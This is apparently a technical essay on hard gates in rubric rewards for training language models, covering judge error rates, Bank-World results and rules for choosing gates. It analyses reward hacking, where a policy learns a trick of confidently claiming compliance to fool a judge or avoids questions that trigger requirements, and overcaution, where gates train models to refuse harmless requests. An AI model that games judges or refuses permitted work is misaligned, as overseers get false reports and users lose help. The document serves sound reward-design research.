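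A gate on the Essential items would enforce the definition, but the labels may not be accurate enough for that. One of the printed science questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer only names ethanol, but a second Essential item in the rubric requires an explanation based on polarity, so a gate would give the reference answer zero. The reference answer may be at fault, since the question includes "why". RLR3's check that a trusted answer meets every essential criterion would catch the conflict either way.

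The medical instructions also give "The final answer is (B)" as an example of an Optional item, and later as an Essential one if the format requires a conclusion. Changing the label from Optional to Essential raises the item's weight from 0.3 to 1.0 in the sum, but with a gate, the label determines whether a response that omits this sentence loses its entire reward.

Pitfalls are riskier still. The instructions require the model to begin them with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so a response that fits the description has made the mistake. But a footnote describes pitfalls as positively worded, so satisfying one adds to the reward. If the training code reversed the direction of a gated pitfall, it would give zero reward to the responses that avoided the mistake.

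Labels didn't help much even when they were used as weights. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the labels, and 34.9% with only the Essential items.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, compared several ways for a model to judge how important each criterion is. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and measured how often the preferred response scored higher. On one benchmark, it did so 77.1% of the time with equal weights, 77.8% with weights that GPT-4.1 assigned in one pass, and 78.2% with labels like those of Gunjal and colleagues. On another benchmark, the one-pass weights did worse than equal weights.

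The paper's own method prompts the model to pick the more important of two criteria, in both orders, and treats the pair as equal if the answers conflict. It reached 79.5% on the first benchmark. Asking about all the pairs in a single query usually lowered accuracy, so a model's judgments of importance depend on how the question is asked.

Such comparisons can rank criteria, but they can't establish that any of them is essential. Some item usually ranks first, even in a rubric for a birthday poem. Yang and colleagues also warn that in fields such as healthcare, the model may not know enough to judge importance.

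### Expert judgment

In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of financial and legal questions, experts gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with 8 to 10 meaning critically important. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and the experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria, but this review covered whether each criterion was clear and valid, not what weight it should have. If a designer gated every criterion weighted 8 or more, the choice between a 7 and an 8 would determine whether a criterion became a gate.

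*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, requires each mandatory criterion to correspond to a specific failure with a real-world consequence. In one task, an employee's goals must depend only on that employee's own work, because someone building a legal case could blame uncooperative teammates for missing a shared goal. Experts can agree that this failure is real even if they disagree about the ideal answer.

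If any mandatory criterion fails, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar\imath,$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar\imath$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that pass. Because of the 0.40, a response that passes only the mandatory criteria still scores well above one that fails them.

Simulated experts are a cheaper option. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), five expert personas propose objectives for a task and rate how relevant each criterion is to each objective. Low ratings could reveal a gate that serves no important purpose, but the personas may miss the same problems as the model that plays them.

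### Rules of the domain

A bank's own rules can determine which failures trigger a hard gate. Rupawalla's Bank-World tests agents on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, where certain payments need prior approval.

In half of the tasks, the agent works from a single assignment. Each of these tasks has two mandatory criteria, the main answer (weight 0.35 to 0.40) and the required actions (weight 0.14 to 0.20). The reward is the hard gate $G \cdot S$ from the first section, which equals the weighted sum $S$ if every mandatory criterion passes and zero otherwise.

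In the other half, a simulated manager can supply information and change the instructions. Here $D$ code checks with verdicts $d_j$ count for half the reward:

$$r = G\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_j d_j}{D} + \frac{1}{2}\,S\right).$$

The mandatory requirements in these tasks vary and can include both rubric criteria and code checks.

All 25 required-actions criteria in the single-assignment tasks have what Rupawalla calls authoritative bindings, which are code checks on the bank's records. If a check fails, the criterion fails regardless of the judge model's verdict, but the judge model can still reject a response that passes the check.

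The gate had a large effect. In 173 of the 800 single-assignment attempts, the agent made the right main decision but didn't complete the required actions. Without the gate, each of these attempts could have earned 0.80 or more. Across all 1,600 attempts, 51% earned zero, 41% earned full marks, and 8% earned partial marks.

Clear rules make good code checks, but the resulting penalties aren't always proportionate to the error. In one attempt, an agent transferred $51,800 when the manager had approved only $43,650. In five others, agents paid the correct loan balance of $33,953.34 under an approval for exactly $33,973.81. All six attempts earned zero, although transferring $8,150 too much seems far worse than paying $20.47 less than the approved amount.

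Rupawalla left some failures outside the gate. In one equipment-financing task, six attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol overwrote a review note and lost a fact it contained. They failed a conduct criterion worth 0.07 but still averaged about 0.92.

### Failures seen in training

Rubicon and CARE turn exploits found in training into gates. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds the criteria it finds to the weighted sum instead of gating them. A language model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It writes new criteria based on the differences and merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria to add.

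Many differences between answers are too small to justify a gate. In one example, two answers explain how to test for carbon dioxide with limewater, and one adds a correct but unnecessary fact about solubility. Comparing answers can show a designer what the rubric misses, but someone still has to decide which omissions are serious.

### What false fails cost

A *false fail* is a verdict that rejects a response which meets the criterion. Suppose the judge does this with probability $f$ on each of $k$ gated items, independently. A response that meets all of them gets zero with probability

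$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

| False-fail rate | 1 gate | 3 gates | 5 gates | 10 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |

If a judge wrongly fails compliant responses on each gate 5% of the time, a rubric with five gates gives zero reward to 23% of fully compliant responses. If all of the roughly eight new criteria from Rezaei and colleagues' method were gates, that share would be 34%.

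A false fail does much less damage in a weighted sum than at a gate. In a rubric of ten equally weighted items, each false fail lowers the score by 0.1, so a perfect response scores 0.95 on average at a 5% error rate. If five of the items are gates, the average drops to 0.75.

Under GRPO, these mistakes matter most when the policy is doing well. With five gates, each with a 5% false-fail rate, 87% of groups of eight fully compliant rollouts contain at least one that the judge wrongly zeroes. If the judge wrongly zeroes exactly one and the other seven earn equal rewards, the group's entire update comes from that mistake, and the zeroed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had really broken the rule.

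Real false-fail rates can be well above 5%. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge model's verdicts on answers to legal questions with human raters' verdicts. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge rejected 15% of those, often because they were correct but not specific enough. It accepted only 3% of the answers that the humans rejected. These figures are for whole answers, so the rates for individual rubric items could differ.

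*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar imbalance on rubric items for research plans. Three judge models confirmed 89% to 98% of the violations that human experts identified, but they were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they accepted partial fulfilment less often. In contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues documented lenient training judges, which gave credit that stronger judges refused.

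### What false passes cost

A *false pass* is a verdict that a response meets the criterion when it doesn't. It adds 0.1 to the reward under the ten-item sum, but under a gate it can raise the reward from zero to full marks.

Suppose both error rates are 5%, and a response violates one of five gated items. It passes only if the judge wrongly accepts that item and judges the other four correctly, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%. A fully compliant response passes 77% of the time, so it is 19 times as likely to pass. That ratio is 0.95/0.05 for any number of gates. Adding unrelated gates therefore gives zero reward to more compliant responses without separating them any better from those with a single violation.

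False passes are a bigger problem when the policy rarely complies. If a single gate gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time and 1% of responses comply, true passes make up 0.95% of all responses and false passes 4.95%, so 84% of the responses that pass the gate violate it. When 50% of responses comply, only 5% of passing responses violate it.

Requiring a response to pass both a judge and a code check, as Bank-World does, reduces false passes but increases false fails. If each accepts 5% of violations and rejects 5% of compliant responses, and their errors are independent, the combination accepts 0.25% of violations but rejects nearly 10% of compliant responses. The code checks therefore need to accept every valid way of doing a task. For example, when a customer's credits are subject to fees, Rupawalla's checks accept either a credit with the fees deducted or a full credit followed by separate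 charges.

### Random and systematic errors

When every response in a group violates the gate, a random false pass reinforces one of them. Over many groups, random errors favor each kind of violation equally often, so the effect averages out. A systematic error favors the same kind of response every time, and the policy can learn to write more responses of that kind.

The idealized updates from the discussion of CARE, applied to expected rewards, show how much this matters. Suppose 20% of the policy's responses comply and always earn a reward of 1, and two judges each wrongly accept 5% of violations. One judge errs at random. The other accepts every violation that contains a particular trick, such as a confident claim that the response has met the requirement, and rejects all other violations. The table shows the policy's responses after updates that multiply the probability of a response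 with a reward of 1 by $e^5$, or about 148.

| Response | Before training | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 20% | 96.7% | 81.6% |
| Violates, with the trick | 4% | 0.2% | 16.3% |
| Violates, without the trick | 76% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

Before training, the two judges would show the same error rate in a test. After training, the systematic judge accepts 89% of the remaining violations. More training won't remove the trick, because responses that use it get the same reward as compliant ones. If responses with the trick also scored slightly higher on the minor items, they would eventually replace the compliant ones.

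Systematic false fails also do lasting harm. If a judge always rejects a safe dose written in an unfamiliar unit, the policy learns to avoid that unit, even for patients who use it.

A second judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over the permitted answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts were the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

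Suppose a gate applies only when two judges both reject a response, and each judge wrongly fails 5% of compliant responses. If their errors were independent, the gate would wrongly zero the reward for 0.25% of compliant responses. If the second judge repeated 96% of the first one's mistakes, that share would be 4.8%. The true overlap is probably lower, since the 96% figure covers only the most confident errors.

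High agreement between judges is weak evidence that a gate is accurate. In Bank-World, two judge models agreed on 97.0% of the single-assignment criteria they assessed, but Rupawalla notes that this doesn't show that the grades are right. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are natural candidates for gates. Their three main LLM judges matched the physicians' majority verdict only 70% to 80% of the time.

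### When refusing is the safest way to pass

A safety gate can teach a policy to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a refusal always passes the gate and scores $b$ on the rest of the rubric, while a helpful answer passes with probability $q$ and scores $h$. Helping earns more on average only if

$$qh > b.$$

If nothing in the rubric rewards helping, then $h = b$, and refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is below 1. This happens even if every helpful answer is safe, because the judge will sometimes reject one by mistake. With a 5% false-fail rate, helping earns on average 95% of what refusing earns.

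Rewarding help fixes this for ordinary questions. If a helpful answer scores 0.9 and a polite refusal scores 0.2, helping earns more on average as long as it passes the gate at least 23% of the time. On a borderline question where the judge accepts only 20% of helpful answers, the policy still learns to refuse. OpenAI's safe-completion reward makes this less likely by giving partial credit for borderline safety and very little for a bare refusal.

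Bank-World also makes the permitted work mandatory, so an agent that does nothing scores zero on 45 of the 50 tasks, even though it breaks no payment rules. On the other five, it could score a maximum of between 0.67 and 0.90, depending on the task, if the judge accepted every criterion it assessed.

Without such a requirement, a cautious agent's unfinished work could often go unnoticed. In one task, the agent had to keep a bank review confidential and still write the customer a permitted summary. Grok 4.7 completed the summary in only one of eight attempts. In another, the agent had to hold funds and arrange to verify the recipient. GPT-6.1 Sol arranged the verification every time, while the other three models each did so in only one or two of eight attempts.

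Requiring helpful work adds another gate, where the judge will wrongly fail some responses. A designer who isn't sure the judge can recognize completed work could reward it in the summed score instead, as long as refusals score poorly there.

### Rules for choosing a gate

An item should gate only if failing it makes the response unusable. This rule rests mostly on reasoning, because none of the training experiments above compared gates on serious failures with gates on minor ones. ProRubric's single-group variant comes closest. It gated minor items along with major ones, which reduced coverage somewhat but did not reduce appropriateness. Rubicon's veto on praise is a sensible exception, because it protects the judge's other scores.

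The judge also has to be reliable on the gated item. With five gates, keeping wrongful zeros below 5% requires a false-fail rate of about 1% on each. A code check may achieve that, but the judges measured above are far from it. CARE's results without reference answers also give some indirect support for requiring a reliable judge.

A judge isn't necessarily reliable on an item just because the item is important. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judge models on 931 criteria for research reports. They agreed on 80.8% of verdicts for the most important criteria, 80.9% for the middle group, and 74.2% for the least important. If the judge often gets a critical item wrong, a cap or a soft gate limits the damage from wrong verdicts. GEAR's lead over hard gating offers some support for this.

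The evidence that the policy must sometimes pass the gate is much better, and includes RuACT's count of unreachable criteria and the results from Bank-World. Bank-World ran eight attempts for each of 200 combinations of model and task, so each combination is comparable to a GRPO group. Every attempt earned zero in 42 combinations and full marks in 23, so about a third would have given no learning signal. Still, nobody has tested whether choosing gates by their pass rate improves training. A designer may also want to gate a dangerous failure that the policy never avoids. Hints or a later start are then safer than dropping the gate.

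Finally, the item has to apply to the prompt. A gate that requires an emergency referral makes sense for chest pain, but for a mild cold it would train the policy to send people to hospital unnecessarily. This rule also rests mainly on reasoning, though Bank-World shows how to apply it. If a requirement depends on a message that the agent never receives, Bank-World's code removes that requirement from both the gate and the score. Rupawalla tested this by deleting a customer's question about a second truck along with the agent's reply, and the attempt still earned full marks.

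In training, an agent might exploit that exemption by never asking the question that triggers a requirement. Some Bank-World tasks prevent this by making the question mandatory. In one, the agent has to ask how much money a customer wants to keep for payroll before moving the rest. An agent that guesses the correct $6,000 without asking still fails a mandatory criterion.
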